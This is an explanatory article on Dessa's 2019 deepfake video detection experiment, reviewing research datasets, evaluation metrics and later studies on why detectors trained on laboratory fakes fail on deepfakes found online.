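# Dessa's video deepfake detection research and why detectors fail on real-world videos

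## What was Dessa, and how were deepfake videos detected in 2019?

A deepfake is a video altered or generated with machine learning. The word comes from the screen name of a Reddit user who began putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos in 2017. Two years later, Metz (2019) reported in the New York Times article *Internet companies prepare to fight the 'deepfake' future* that most deepfakes were still pornography or jokes. Researchers and lawmakers feared more harmful uses before the 2020 US presidential election, so companies and universities were building detectors, which are models that score how likely a video or its frames are to be fake. Detectors learn from labelled examples, which were scarce, so several of these groups made their own deepfakes using hired actors or ordinary videos they had downloaded. In November 2019 the Canadian company Dessa reported that a detector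 trained on such videos was almost perfect on them but failed on more than 40% of deepfakes from the internet.

Dessa started in Toronto in 2016 as DeepLearni.ng and built machine-learning software for large companies, including a credit card payment project with Scotiabank, according to BetaKit's *Toronto machine learning startup Dessa acquired by Square*. In May 2019 it released an imitation of the podcaster Joe Rogan's voice, which it said could speak any typed phrase. Axios (2019) called the imitation "nearly true to life". Dessa's *We Just Created The Deepest Deepfake Yet. Here's Why* (2019) says that making fakes led the company's engineers to look at how to detect them. The payments company Square (2020) announced on 7 February 2020 that it had bought Dessa, adding that many people knew the firm for its deepfake detection.

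### How a face swap works

Nearly all the deepfakes relevant here are face swaps, in which one person's face, from eyebrows to chin, replaces another's while the hair, body and background stay the same. *Creating, Using, Misusing, and Detecting Deep Fakes* (Farid, 2022) describes a representative method. For each frame of the video, the software synthesizes an image of the new face with the same pose and expression as the old one, fills in any missing patches of skin or hair, and blends the result into the original frame.

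The first step is the hard one, and *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) describes how the original "deepfakes" software does it with a pair of autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that list. The forger trains one autoencoder on pictures of person A and another on pictures of person B, with both sharing a single encoder. Because that encoder has to work for both faces, its numbers tend to describe things that vary in the same way for both, such as pose, expression and lighting. Each person's decoder captures what is particular to that person. The forger then encodes a frame of A and decodes it with B's decoder, which produces B's face with A's expression.

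Dessa, too, used a face swap to make a video of Rogan announcing the end of his podcast. It picked an actor with a similar physique, which matters because the software changes only the face.

The process can leave flaws that a detector can look for. *Celeb-DF* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists the usual ones. The original algorithm produced faces of only 64 by 64 pixels, so the software had to enlarge them to fit, and the skin came out too smooth. Colours did not match between the new face and the head around it. Parts of the old face showed at the edges. Small errors that differed from one frame to the next made the face flicker.

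### From frames to a verdict

A typical detector in 2019 treated a video as a set of still images. It extracted some of the frames, cropped each to the face, scored each crop with an image classifier, and combined the scores.

Rössler and colleagues tracked the face and kept a region 1.3 times its size. The same classifier did far worse when they gave it the whole frame, shrunk to fit. Their best classifier was XceptionNet, an image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. They fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on new data. They replaced its last layer with two outputs, real and fake, trained that new layer by itself for three passes through the data, and then trained the whole network for fifteen more.

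A frame-based detector scores each frame separately, so those scores have to be combined to classify the whole video. Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues (2019), in *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset*, sampled one frame per second and set two thresholds, one for how high a frame must score to count as fake and one for what share of frames must be fake for the video to count as fake. Frames without a detectable face were excluded. If the thresholds were 0.7 and 40%, a 15-second clip with a detectable face in all 15 sampled frames would need six frames above 0.7 to be classified as fake. The thresholds have to be set together, since a lenient one for frames generally calls for a strict one for videos. This kind of detector also ignores motion, so it can't use flicker between frames, one of the more obvious flaws of early deepfakes, unless the individual frames also look wrong.

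### What the scores mean

Researchers split a dataset into a training set, from which the detector learns, and a test set, which they hold back to measure its performance. They often also set aside a validation set for choosing between versions of the model. Accuracy is the share of test items that the detector labels correctly. AUC is the chance that it scores a random fake video above a random real one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUC is useful for comparing detectors because it doesn't require a threshold for calling a video fake. However, a detector with a high AUC can still mislabel many videos, because a threshold that suited one dataset can be wrong for the next.

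Both numbers can mislead when fakes are rare. Imagine that one video in 10,000 is a deepfake, and that a detector is right 99% of the time about fakes and real videos alike. Out of a million videos it will flag 99 of the 100 fakes, and also 9,999 real ones. Dolhansky and colleagues had this problem in mind, as Facebook employees would. They reported recall, the share of fakes that the detector flags, together with a weighted form of precision, the share of flagged videos that really are fake:

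weighted precision = TP / (TP + α·FP)

TP is the number of fakes correctly flagged, and FP is the number of real videos wrongly flagged. The factor α is how much rarer deepfakes are in ordinary traffic than in the dataset. The team thought a realistic value might be around 40 million, but used 100 because the test set had so few real videos that a single false alarm would have changed the result greatly.

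Generalization is how well a detector works on videos that differ from those in its training set. An ordinary test set is a weak check on this because its videos, though new to the detector, usually have the same sources, forging programs and compression settings as the training videos. A cross-dataset test, in which researchers train a detector on one dataset and test it on another, is harder.

### FaceForensics++

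Before Facebook's full dataset appeared, FaceForensics++ was the de facto standard for this research, according to *KoDF* (2021), a paper on a later Korean dataset. Rössler and colleagues, at universities in Munich, Naples and Erlangen, released it in January 2019 because the field had no common benchmark for comparing detectors. They took 1,000 video sequences from YouTube and altered each with four methods, producing 4,000 fake videos. DeepFakes and FaceSwap replace the face, while Face2Face and NeuralTextures change the expression but keep the person's identity. DeepFakes and NeuralTextures rely on neural networks, and FaceSwap and Face2Face use more conventional computer graphics.

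The real videos came from the internet, and the fakes were made in a laboratory. The real videos had to be selected, because the forging methods failed or left strong flaws unless the face was nearly front-on. The team removed clips by hand, including those where something covered the face.

The team also saved the videos at three quality levels, since social networks compress what people upload and compression wipes out fine traces of forgery. One level was raw. The others used H.264, a common video format, once lightly enough that the loss was hardly visible and once heavily. With 720 of the source videos for training, 140 for validation and 140 for testing, these were the accuracies on single images, in percent:

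| | Raw | Light compression | Heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 68.69 | 66.57 | 58.73 |
| Hand-designed features | 97.63 | 70.97 | 55.98 |
| XceptionNet, whole frame | 82.01 | 74.78 | 70.52 |
| XceptionNet, cropped face | 99.26 | 95.73 | 81.00 |

The score in the human row is easy to beat because the 204 participants, mostly computer science students, saw each still image for only two, four or six seconds and never watched a video. But XceptionNet's lead was large, and in 2019 it was reasonable to take scores of 99% or 96% as a sign that detection worked.

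XceptionNet was less accurate on a second test in the same paper. Rössler and colleagues collected another 1,000 videos, altered some of them with the same four methods, resized and recompressed them all in ways they did not disclose, and chose one difficult frame from each. The version of XceptionNet trained on heavily compressed video classified 70.1% of these frames correctly. It did well on the fakes, especially the DeepFakes ones (96.36%), but recognized only 52.4% of the real images as real. Some of those errors may be an artefact, because the system labelled an image "fake" whenever it failed to track a face. Still, accuracy was about eleven points lower than in the first test, even though the second used no new forging methods.

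### The Google–Jigsaw dataset

On 24 September 2019 Google and Jigsaw, a unit of the same parent company, released their own collection of deepfakes. Dufour and Gully (2019) explained in *Contributing Data to Deepfake Detection Research* that they had filmed paid, consenting actors over the past year and swapped their faces with publicly available software, to give researchers material for building detectors. *KoDF* counts 3,068 fakes, made from 363 original videos of 28 people in 16 scenes. Metz's figure of "hundreds" is too low. The actors sat at a table, stood in a hallway or walked down a street while talking to the camera.

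Google's researchers paired the actors at random, so some videos put men's faces on women's bodies or women's faces on men's. A forger trying to fool people would look for a good match, as Dessa did for its Rogan video. The dataset still has some use, but many of its fakes are pairings that such a forger would not choose.

Google was already co-sponsoring the FaceForensics benchmark, so it donated the videos to Rössler and colleagues, who host them alongside their own. According to the project's documentation, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *FaceForensics++*, researchers who fill in the team's request form receive a script that by default downloads both the actor videos and the YouTube-based ones. Someone who downloaded FaceForensics++ from late September 2019 onward might have two rather different collections, so the name alone does not show which fakes a detector was trained on.

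### Facebook's challenge and Celeb-DF

Facebook (2019) had announced its Deepfake Detection Challenge on 5 September, with Microsoft, the Partnership on AI (a coalition of companies and civil society groups) and academics from several universities. It was to be an open contest with a purpose-built dataset, and Facebook put more than $10 million into the effort. The preview of the dataset that Dolhansky and colleagues published in October held about 5,200 clips of 66 paid actors. The actors filmed themselves and chose their own lighting and backgrounds, so the footage was more varied than a film crew's. Facebook used two face-swapping methods and deliberately did not describe them. It also degraded many test clips by reducing their frame rate, resolution or encoding quality.

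Dolhansky and colleagues tested an XceptionNet, trained on FaceForensics++, on the preview dataset. When it flagged a clip it was right 93% of the time, but it flagged only 8.4% of the fakes. They had tuned the thresholds to put avoiding false alarms far ahead of catching fakes, so the low recall doesn't cleanly measure how badly the detector generalized. The full contest opened on 11 December with more than 100,000 videos, according to Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site* (2019). Farid reports that the top model eventually reached about 65% accuracy on held-back videos.

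A group at the University at Albany and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences posted Celeb-DF in late September. Li and colleagues made the dataset because they believed existing research fakes were so visibly flawed that a high score on them proved little. They collected 408 real videos from YouTube, 158 of them showing 13 celebrities, and made 795 face swaps from the celebrity footage with an improved algorithm. The algorithm generated faces of 256 by 256 pixels, matched colours better, hid the edges of the old face and reduced flicker. Li, Yang and colleagues later enlarged the collection to 5,639 fakes in *Celeb-DF (v2)* (2020).

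They ran nine published detectors on the first version of Celeb-DF without retraining them. XceptionNet, trained on FaceForensics++, had an AUC of 0.997 on that dataset's DeepFakes videos and 0.387 on Celeb-DF. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector usually rated real material as more suspicious than fake. None of the nine scored above 0.557 on Celeb-DF.

Li and colleagues suggested two reasons. The flaws that detectors relied on were mostly gone, and many of the detectors had not been trained on Celeb-DF videos. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the new fakes were both cleaner and unfamiliar. The test set was also small, with 61 fakes and 38 real videos. The team designed Celeb-DF to look like the deepfakes then circulating online, but it made all the fakes itself, as Google, Facebook and the FaceForensics++ team had made theirs.

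## What did Dessa test, and what did it find?

Dessa's engineers tested a detector trained on videos that Google had made with paid actors, according to Metz's brief account in the New York Times. It identified Google's videos with almost perfect accuracy, but failed more than 40% of the time on deepfakes taken from across the internet. The engineers "eventually fixed the problem", but only after rebuilding the detector with the help of videos found "in the wild".

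Metz gives no exact score for the Google videos and doesn't say how many videos either test used. He also doesn't say how the engineers separated training videos from test videos, which matters because the Google collection has only 28 actors. If the engineers split it at random, the same faces and rooms would have appeared in both sets, and a near-perfect score would be weak evidence of how well the detector works on other deepfakes.

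Popular Science's *Microsoft’s new video authenticator could help weed out dangerous deepfakes* later likened Dessa's success on the Google videos to that of the winner of Facebook's challenge, which scored 82% on familiar data. The 82% figure doesn't measure Dessa's detector, which Metz described as close to perfect.

### The released code

Dessa published code for a video detector on GitHub, a website for sharing software, under the title "Towards deepfake detection that actually works". The code's catalogue entry on Ecosyste.ms, *dessa-oss / DeepFake-Detection*, has topic labels including FaceForensics, PyTorch, ResNet-18, transfer learning and New York Times. The New York Times label is good evidence that this is the project Metz wrote about, but the entry does not specify whether the code builds the detector that failed, the rebuilt one or both.

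PyTorch is a free software library for building neural networks, and ResNet-18 is an image-recognition network with 18 layers. Networks with many layers used to be hard to train. ResNet's designers made them easier to train by giving each small block of layers a shortcut that adds the block's input, x, to its layers' output, F(x). The layers then only have to learn what to change about the input, and can leave it unchanged by making F(x) zero. A standard ResNet-18 takes one still image at a time, so Dessa's detector probably scored videos frame by frame, as most detectors did in 2019.

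Transfer learning means starting from a network already trained for another task, as the FaceForensics++ team did with XceptionNet. That network already detects edges, textures and shapes, so it needs far fewer deepfakes to learn from than one trained from scratch. The labels on Dessa's code do not show how many layers the engineers retrained or how they turned frame scores into a verdict on a video.

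The repository is 10 MB, according to Ecosyste.ms. A ResNet-18 has about 12 million adjustable numbers, which take up more than 40 MB in the usual format, so the repository almost certainly contains neither a trained detector nor a sizeable video collection. Dessa may have stored those elsewhere. Dessa's *DeepFake Audio Detection Tutorial* directs users of its audio detector to Amazon's online storage for the data and trained model, and the video code depends on a package for using the same service.

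The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice. Dessa's GitHub page lists the last update as 22 November 2022, three years after the Times report. This is weak evidence that anyone was still working on deepfakes, because the audio detector and an unrelated image tutorial had their last updates one day earlier, which looks like routine maintenance.

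### The videos from the internet

The internet videos are the most important part of the rebuilt detector, but very little information about them has been published. Metz says that they did not involve paid actors, but doesn't name the websites they came from or say how many there were. Metz also doesn't say what share of the new training data they made up or whether Dessa gave them to other researchers. One of the labels on the code is "deepfake-dataset", which suggests that Dessa released its own dataset, but the label could equally refer to FaceForensics.

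Someone also had to decide which internet videos were deepfakes. This is hard when the uploader means to deceive, so a collection of this kind probably leans towards jokes and demonstrations openly labelled as deepfakes. If Dessa's did, the failure rate is a better estimate for those videos than for deliberate disinformation.

*Cost Sensitive Optimization of Deepfake Detector* (2020) describes a similar test in more detail. The researchers manually downloaded 79 deepfake videos from YouTube and extracted 98 face swaps from them. Ordinary users had made the videos for entertainment, using software the researchers could not identify. The researchers also downloaded 98 samples of real video. With equal numbers of each, a reader can work out both how many fakes a detector misses and how many real videos it wrongly flags.

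### Google's videos or FaceForensics++?

Metz says Dessa trained its detector on Google's videos, while Dessa's code uses the label FaceForensics. Both can be right, because Rössler and colleagues distribute Google's videos with their own.

Dessa may therefore have trained on Google's videos alone or on both collections. The engineers may also have used only the YouTube-based fakes, with Metz simplifying what they did. That seems less likely, because Metz contrasts the internet videos with ones "created with paid actors", which describes Google's dataset but not the rest of FaceForensics++.

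The choice of training videos affects how to interpret the failure. Google's videos show a small cast filmed in a limited set of scenes. Moving from those to the internet changes the people, cameras, compression and forging software all at once, so a detector's failure would not be very surprising. The regular FaceForensics++ videos come from 977 YouTube videos, so a detector trained on them would already have been exposed to a wide range of faces and internet footage. If it still failed on 40% of internet deepfakes, the more likely cause would be the forgeries themselves, which might be better made or might come from unfamiliar software. Dessa's result is consistent with either explanation.

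### What "more than 40%" could mean

Metz's sentence most naturally means that the detector labeled more than 40% of the deepfakes as real. But people sometimes say a detector was tested on deepfakes when the test also included real videos. In that case, "failed" could cover any wrong answer, including labeling a real video as fake.

Suppose that Dessa had 100 deepfakes from the internet, and take the failure rate as exactly 40%. On the natural reading, the detector caught 60 and missed 40. Now add 100 real internet videos. These are some of the results that a reporter could sum up as "failed 40% of the time":

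| Fakes missed, out of 100 | Real videos flagged, out of 100 | Error over all 200 videos |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 20% |
| 40 | 40 | 40% |
| 80 | 0 | 40% |
| 0 | 80 | 40% |

A detector that missed 40 fakes but flagged no real videos would be quite useful, because a moderator could trust its warnings. One that made 40 mistakes of each kind would be only a little better than tossing a coin, which gets half of them wrong. If a detector missed 80 fakes but raised no false alarms, the only problem might be a threshold too strict for internet videos, which the engineers could try lowering. A detector that caught every fake but flagged 80 of the 100 real videos would be useless to a company like YouTube, because nearly all the videos people upload there are real.

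Detectors do sometimes produce this many false alarms. *Pulse or Provenance?* (2026) examines detectors that look for a person's pulse in slight changes of skin colour. The researchers trained them on real and fake videos from Celeb-DF++, a later dataset related to Celeb-DF, then tested them on real videos from FaceForensics++. The detectors labelled 99% or more of those real videos as fake. They had apparently learned to recognize where a video came from. Such a detector could score almost perfectly on a test containing only unfamiliar deepfakes, because it would call nearly everything fake. So even if Dessa's figure does refer to missed fakes, judging the detector also requires knowing how often it labels real videos as fake.

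The number of videos tested also affects how precisely the failure rate can be estimated. If the detector failed on 8 out of 20, a standard 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on similar videos runs from about 22% to 61%. For 40 out of 100 the interval is 31% to 50%, and for 400 out of 1,000 it is 37% to 43%. These intervals assume the videos are independent, so they are probably too narrow if several came from the same creator. A test of 20 videos could show a sharp drop from near-perfect accuracy, but not whether the detector was failing on a quarter of internet deepfakes or on more than half.

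Dessa's audio detector shows how much a single score can leave out. The company released it in late September 2019, as Axios' *Revenge of the deepfake detectives* (2019) reported, to catch the kind of synthetic speech that had recently been used to cheat a chief executive out of $240,000. The engineers trained it on short clips from a competition called ASVspoof 2019, which they had converted to spectrograms, or pictures of how the frequencies in a sound change over time. They also tested it on voices from RealTalk, Dessa's own speech synthesizer. Dessa describes the released model as a simple baseline and reports an accuracy of 85% and an F1 score of 0.58 on the test set.

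The F1 score combines recall and precision into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

If fakes are the target, TP and FP are the detector's correct and false alarms, as before, and FN is the number of fakes it missed. For 1,000 clips, an accuracy of 85% means 150 mistakes, so FP + FN = 150, and an F1 of 0.58 requires a TP of about 104. If all 150 mistakes were missed fakes, the detector caught only 104 of 254 fakes, or 41%. If they were all false alarms, it caught all 104 fakes, but 59% of its warnings were wrong. In that case, a program that called every clip real would be more accurate than Dessa's detector, with 896 of 1,000 clips right. Dessa does not specify whether it counted fake or real clips as the target. If it counted real clips, the arithmetic is the same with the labels exchanged.

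This doesn't show how good the video detector was, because it was a different model working on different data. But an accuracy of 85% sounds less respectable alongside the F1 score, and the Times report gives only one number for the video detector.

### Did the rebuilt detector work?

Metz reports that the rebuild fixed the problem, but gives no score and doesn't describe the test. Dessa could have used a demanding test, with internet deepfakes from creators and websites that had contributed nothing to the new training data. The test could also have been much easier. Suppose that Dessa had 100 internet deepfakes, ten from each of ten creators, and held back 20 at random for testing. Nearly every test video would then closely resemble videos in the training set, made with the same software and often showing the same faces. The rebuilt detector might do very well on those 20 for the same reason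 that the original did well on Google's videos. To find out whether it could handle a new creator, the engineers would have to hold back every video by two of the ten.

Real videos raise a similar problem. If Dessa added deepfakes from the internet but kept Google's footage as its real examples, the detector could learn to treat anything that looked like an internet upload as fake. It would then reliably catch internet deepfakes but also flag ordinary internet videos. Adding real videos from the same websites would remove that shortcut, but only for those websites. *Pulse or Provenance?* shows why, because some of the pulse detectors that flagged nearly all the real FaceForensics++ videos mostly accepted a set of real YouTube videos that researchers had collected in the same way as the real videos in Celeb-DF. Anyone who checked for false alarms only on that set would have missed the problem.

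Metz writes that the rebuild proved a detector is only as good as its training data. That is plausible, but "rebuilding" might also have involved a different network, longer training or more videos. To isolate the effect of the internet videos, Dessa would have had to train the same network twice on equal amounts of data, with and without internet videos, and test both versions on the same new deepfakes. Metz mentions no such comparison in the Times report.

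Ragavan Thurairatnam, Dessa's founder and head of machine learning, thought the difficulty would not go away. "Unlike other problems, this one is constantly changing," he told the Times. Matthias Niessner of the Technical University of Munich, who was working with Google on deepfakes, and other researchers told Metz that detectors can improve quickly, but only with a constant stream of examples of the latest techniques. Such examples were scarce, and privacy and copyright sometimes kept companies from sharing the ones they had. Dessa's experiment fits Thurairatnam's view but does not test it, because the engineers compared videos from two sources rather than two periods. To measure how quickly a detector goes out of date, they would have had to run the same unchanged detector on internet deepfakes from successive months.

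## Did others find the same failure, and what causes it?

Dessa was early in reporting this failure, but not first. At a conference in September 2018, Khodabakhsh, Ramachandra and colleagues presented *Fake Face Detection Methods*, which tested whether detectors generalize, using 53,000 images from 150 videos produced in several ways. Three months later, *ForensicTransfer* reported that neural networks trained on one forging method did much worse on others.

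Brockschmidt, Shang and Wu, in *On the Generality of Facial Forgery Detection*, tested XceptionNet and MesoNet, a much smaller network designed for deepfakes. They probably did the work some months before Dessa's announcement, since they consulted their web sources in late July 2019. They took three kinds of fake from FaceForensics++ and used the same source videos to make three more, with the programs GANnotation, ICface and X2Face. They trained each network on some kinds and tested it on all six. MesoNet rarely recognized more than 20% of the fakes of a kind it had not been trained on, and XceptionNet did worse. Training on more kinds helped a little, but the networks then mislabelled more real faces.

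Training on internet deepfakes also predates Dessa. MesoNet's developers trained the original version on 175 deepfake videos from YouTube in 2018, according to Pu, Mangaokar and colleagues (2021) in *Deepfake Videos in the Wild*. Dessa's contribution was to directly compare a detector's results on research videos with its results on deepfakes that strangers had put online. In *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, Facebook researchers Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) cite Dessa's article, by Rayhane Mama and Sam Shi, for the claim that detectors trained on datasets like FaceForensics++ usually fail on real deepfakes.

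### Later tests on internet deepfakes

*Cost Sensitive Optimization of Deepfake Detector*, the December 2020 paper with 79 YouTube deepfakes, measures the failure by equal error rate. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real videos it wrongly flags. The researchers trained several networks on FaceForensics++ and a smaller research dataset, DeepfakeTIMIT. The network that did best on research videos had an equal error rate of 6% on them and 32% on the YouTube set. The YouTube set had 98 fake and 98 real samples, so the network missed about 32 fakes and wrongly flagged about 32 real samples.

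For a much larger test, Pu and colleagues collected 1,869 deepfakes in February and March 2020, 1,062 from YouTube and 807 from the Chinese site Bilibili. WildDeepfake, another collection from the same period, drew on 707 internet videos. The size of Dessa's collection is unknown. Pu and colleagues searched for words such as "deepfake", so they too found mostly videos whose makers admitted they were fake. They also left out pornography.

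They ran seven published detectors on equal numbers of real and fake videos, without retraining them. The scores are percentages:

| Detector | F1, FaceForensics++ | F1, internet | Precision, internet | Recall, internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapsuleForensics | 95 | 77 | 69 | 86 |
| DSP-FWA | 93 | 76 | 63 | 95 |
| MesoNet | 67 | 74 | 64 | 87 |
| FWA | 81 | 73 | 60 | 93 |
| VA | 58 | 67 | 52 | 95 |
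| Multi-Task | 66 | 67 | 51 | 99 |
| XceptionNet | 100 | 66 | 67 | 66 |

A program that called every video fake would have an F1 score of 67 on this test, and Multi-Task did almost exactly that. XceptionNet is the closest parallel to Dessa's detector. It was perfect on FaceForensics++, which it had trained on, but missed 34% of the internet deepfakes and wrongly flagged about a third of the real videos. These results somewhat overstate how well the detectors work, because Pu and colleagues chose the rule for combining frame scores that gave each detector its best F1.

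The same detectors scored lower on unfamiliar research videos than on the internet videos. On a mixture of fakes from six research datasets, CapsuleForensics scored 66 and XceptionNet 60, and XceptionNet scored only 38 on Celeb-DF. So whether a video is familiar to the detector may matter more than where it comes from, and Dessa might have seen a similar drop if it had tested its detector on another laboratory's fakes.

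Internet deepfakes differed from research ones in ways that affect detection. When YouTube uploaders named their software, it was DeepFaceLab 94% of the time, a free program that was not used to make any of the six research datasets. All the Bilibili videos came from Zao, a phone app that puts the user's face into film scenes. About 26% of the internet deepfakes showed more than one face, compared with at most 8% in any research dataset. Nearly a third ran for more than 100 seconds, and some contained long stretches with no fake face.

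Those stretches can cause a detector to miss a fake if it averages its scores over the whole video. Suppose 30% of the frames contain a fake face and score 0.9, while the rest score 0.1. The average is 0.34, so the detector labels the video real even though it classified every frame correctly. Pu and colleagues therefore took the most suspicious face in each frame and averaged only the highest-scoring frames.

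They also tried something close to Dessa's rebuild. Retraining CapsuleForensics with 50 of the internet deepfakes raised its F1 score on internet videos from 77 to 91. Retraining it instead on 240 fake and 240 real videos from the six research datasets raised its score on research videos to 93 but lowered its score on internet videos to 71. The network was the same throughout, so these results support Dessa's claim that the source of the training videos matters.

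The figure of 91 is probably too optimistic. Pu and colleagues picked the 50 videos at random, and just 16 channels had uploaded 75% of the YouTube deepfakes, so many test videos would have shared a creator with a training video. Retraining also lowered the detector's score on Facebook's videos from 63 to 48. Retraining MesoNet in the same way lowered its score on internet videos from 74 to 62.

### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

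Facebook's contest tested far more detectors. Entrants received 119,154 ten-second clips of 486 people, and 100,000 of the clips were fake. A public leaderboard ranked their models on 4,000 clips of 214 other people. The final ranking used 10,000 hidden clips. Half of these were Facebook's own clips, showing another 260 people, and half were real and fake videos from the internet. Facebook altered many clips in both tests, for example by adding blur or text, and used a few alterations, such as a dog-face filter, only in the hidden test.

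The contest drew 2,114 participants. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) gives the best accuracy as 82.56% on the public test and 65.18% on the hidden test. These figures come from different models, since Selim Seferbekov's winning entry had ranked fourth on the public test. The runner-up had ranked 37th.

The percentages were probably calculated from log loss, not by counting the videos each model labelled correctly. The contest ranked models by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a model that says 50% for every video scores 0.69. Seferbekov's log loss was 0.42798, and e^(−0.42798) is 0.6518, which matches the published "accuracy" of 65.18%. If Meta calculated it that way, 65.18% is a kind of average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct answers, and the share of videos it labelled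 correctly could be quite different.

Dolhansky and colleagues break down the log loss of the five winners by the source of the hidden clips:

| Model | Facebook's clips | Internet clips |
|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| WM | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NTechLab | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 0.216 | 0.662 |

Converted in the same way, Seferbekov's scores become 82% on Facebook's clips and 52% on the internet clips. The 82% is about as good as the best public result, so nearly all of the drop came from the internet videos and very little from the new faces or filters. On the internet videos, NTechLab's model scored worse than a model that answered 50% every time would have.

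Log loss heavily penalizes overconfidence, so it makes the models look worse than they were at ranking fakes above real videos. The best AUC on the internet clips was 0.734, well above chance. But if Seferbekov's model had been set to catch 90% of the internet fakes, 46% of the videos it flagged would have been real. Dolhansky and colleagues took the AUC as proof that a detector trained on their dataset can generalize to real deepfakes. Meta called detection "still very much an unsolved problem". Both descriptions are fair, but Meta's is more relevant to anyone who wanted to use one of these models in 2020.

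### Cause 1: traces of particular forging methods

The internet videos in these tests differed from the training videos in many ways at once, so the tests confirm the failure but don't show which differences caused it.

Brockschmidt and colleagues varied the forging method but kept the people, scenes and compression levels the same across six kinds of fake, so only the method could have caused the networks to fail. They probably fail because training rewards a network for using any pattern that separates fakes from real videos, and the easiest pattern may be a faint trace left by one program's way of enlarging or blending a face. A fake from another program doesn't have that trace, so the detector classifies it as real.

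A second experiment in the same paper examined how much the traces overlap. The team took a network trained on one method, froze everything except its final layers, and retrained those on another method. If the network then did well, its frozen layers must already have been picking up patterns useful for the second method. They measured this with

f(x, y) = z_y / z_x

where z_x is the share of fakes the original network caught for method x, and z_y is the share the retrained one caught for method y. MesoNet's patterns for the DeepFakes method were enough to identify fakes made with GANnotation and ICface, but the reverse was not true. So some methods make better training material than others.

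Li and colleagues later used a similar design for Celeb-DF++ (2025), keeping Celeb-DF's real videos and adding fakes made with many newer methods.

A detector can sometimes catch deepfakes made with a program it wasn't trained on. CapsuleForensics missed only 12% of the internet deepfakes known to come from DeepFaceLab, which was not in its training data. It missed 36% of those from FaceSwap, the autoencoder program used to make many of its training videos (not the graphics method of the same name in FaceForensics++). Only about 14 videos came from FaceSwap and another program, FakeApp, combined, so the difference could be due to chance. DeepFaceLab began as a modified copy of FaceSwap, which may be why a detector trained on FaceSwap videos could catch those made with DeepFaceLab.

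### Cause 2: compression and resizing

Controlled tests also show that platforms' processing of uploads causes failures. In *Bridging the Gap*, Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025) used FaceForensics++ videos that an earlier team had uploaded to Facebook and YouTube in 2021. They trained four networks, including XceptionNet, on the original files and tested them on the uploaded copies, where the networks missed many more fakes. The people, scenes and forgeries were identical, so only the platforms' processing could have caused the drop. Fine-tuning on 280 uploaded videos recovered much of the loss. On real Facebook videos, the networks' results were nearly the same whether or not they had trained on uploaded copies. Results were also similar with copies the team uploaded in 2025.

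The compression of the training videos matters too. Li and colleagues tested three versions of XceptionNet that differed only in how heavily the FaceForensics++ training videos were compressed. On Google's actor videos, the version trained on raw video had an AUC of 0.539, barely better than guessing. Training on lightly compressed video raised the AUC to 0.859, while training on heavily compressed video raised it only to 0.658. Dessa could therefore have got very different results from the same network and the same fakes, depending on which copies it downloaded.

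Training on compressed video gives only partial protection. When Li and colleagues compressed Celeb-DF heavily, the AUC of the detector version trained on lightly compressed video fell from 0.653 to 0.525. They say compression does not significantly affect this version, but that is true only of light compression. Looking at changes over time doesn't avoid the problem either. *Dynamic texture analysis for detecting fake faces in video sequences* (2020) describes a detector that examines how textures change between frames, and heavy compression cut its accuracy by around 20%, to about 70%.

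Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, measured the effects of compression and unfamiliar content separately and found that either can weaken newer detectors. They used many kinds of AI-generated and edited videos, not just face swaps. To simulate repeated reposting, they compressed videos with settings measured on platforms such as TikTok and WhatsApp. Within five rounds, the AUC of WaveRep, a detector that relies on fine image detail, fell from 0.93 to nearly 0.5. The AUC of Skyra-RL, which is built on a model that handles both images and text, fell from 0.74 to 0.63 on unfamiliar generators and content before any compression.

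### Cause 3: selection and polish

People who post deepfakes can discard bad results, train the software for longer and correct mistakes by hand. A research team making thousands of fakes usually publishes whatever the software produces. This difference probably makes internet deepfakes harder to detect, but the evidence for this cause is weaker than for the first two.

In the 79-video YouTube test, the researchers looked at which fakes their detectors missed. The detectors caught the cruder fakes, but most of the collection was better made than the training videos, and the detectors missed those. They may have missed them because the videos came from unfamiliar programs, not because they were better made.

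*Fooling State-of-the-Art Deepfake Detection with High-Quality Deepfakes* (2023) comes closer to a direct test. The researchers made 90 careful face swaps and ran them through a detector that had generalized well across several research datasets. Its performance dropped drastically. Fine-tuning on the new fakes showed that they still contained usable clues. However, the team used a new autoencoder and a new blending technique, so the method changed along with the quality.

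Pu and colleagues' results also count against polish as the main cause. CapsuleForensics caught 80% of the YouTube deepfakes and 78% of the mixed research fakes, but if polish mattered most, the research fakes should have been easier to catch. A cleaner experiment would use one program on the same pairs of faces and vary only the training time and the amount of manual correction.

### Cause 4: a narrow range of people, poses and scenes

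WildDeepfake's creators argued that detectors fail on real-world videos because research datasets have few actors, scenes and forging programs, according to *A Review of Deep Learning-based Approaches for Deepfake Content Detection* (2022). Dolhansky and colleagues likewise thought that earlier datasets, including Google's with its 28 actors, had too few people for detectors to generalize well. This is plausible, but Facebook's dataset had more people, clips and forging methods, so it's unclear from its results which of these helped.

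The contest shows that unfamiliar faces need not be a problem, since the winning models trained on 486 people and did well on Facebook's clips of 260 new people. Varied training data isn't sufficient, though. Retraining CapsuleForensics on a mixture of six research datasets did not improve its score on internet videos.

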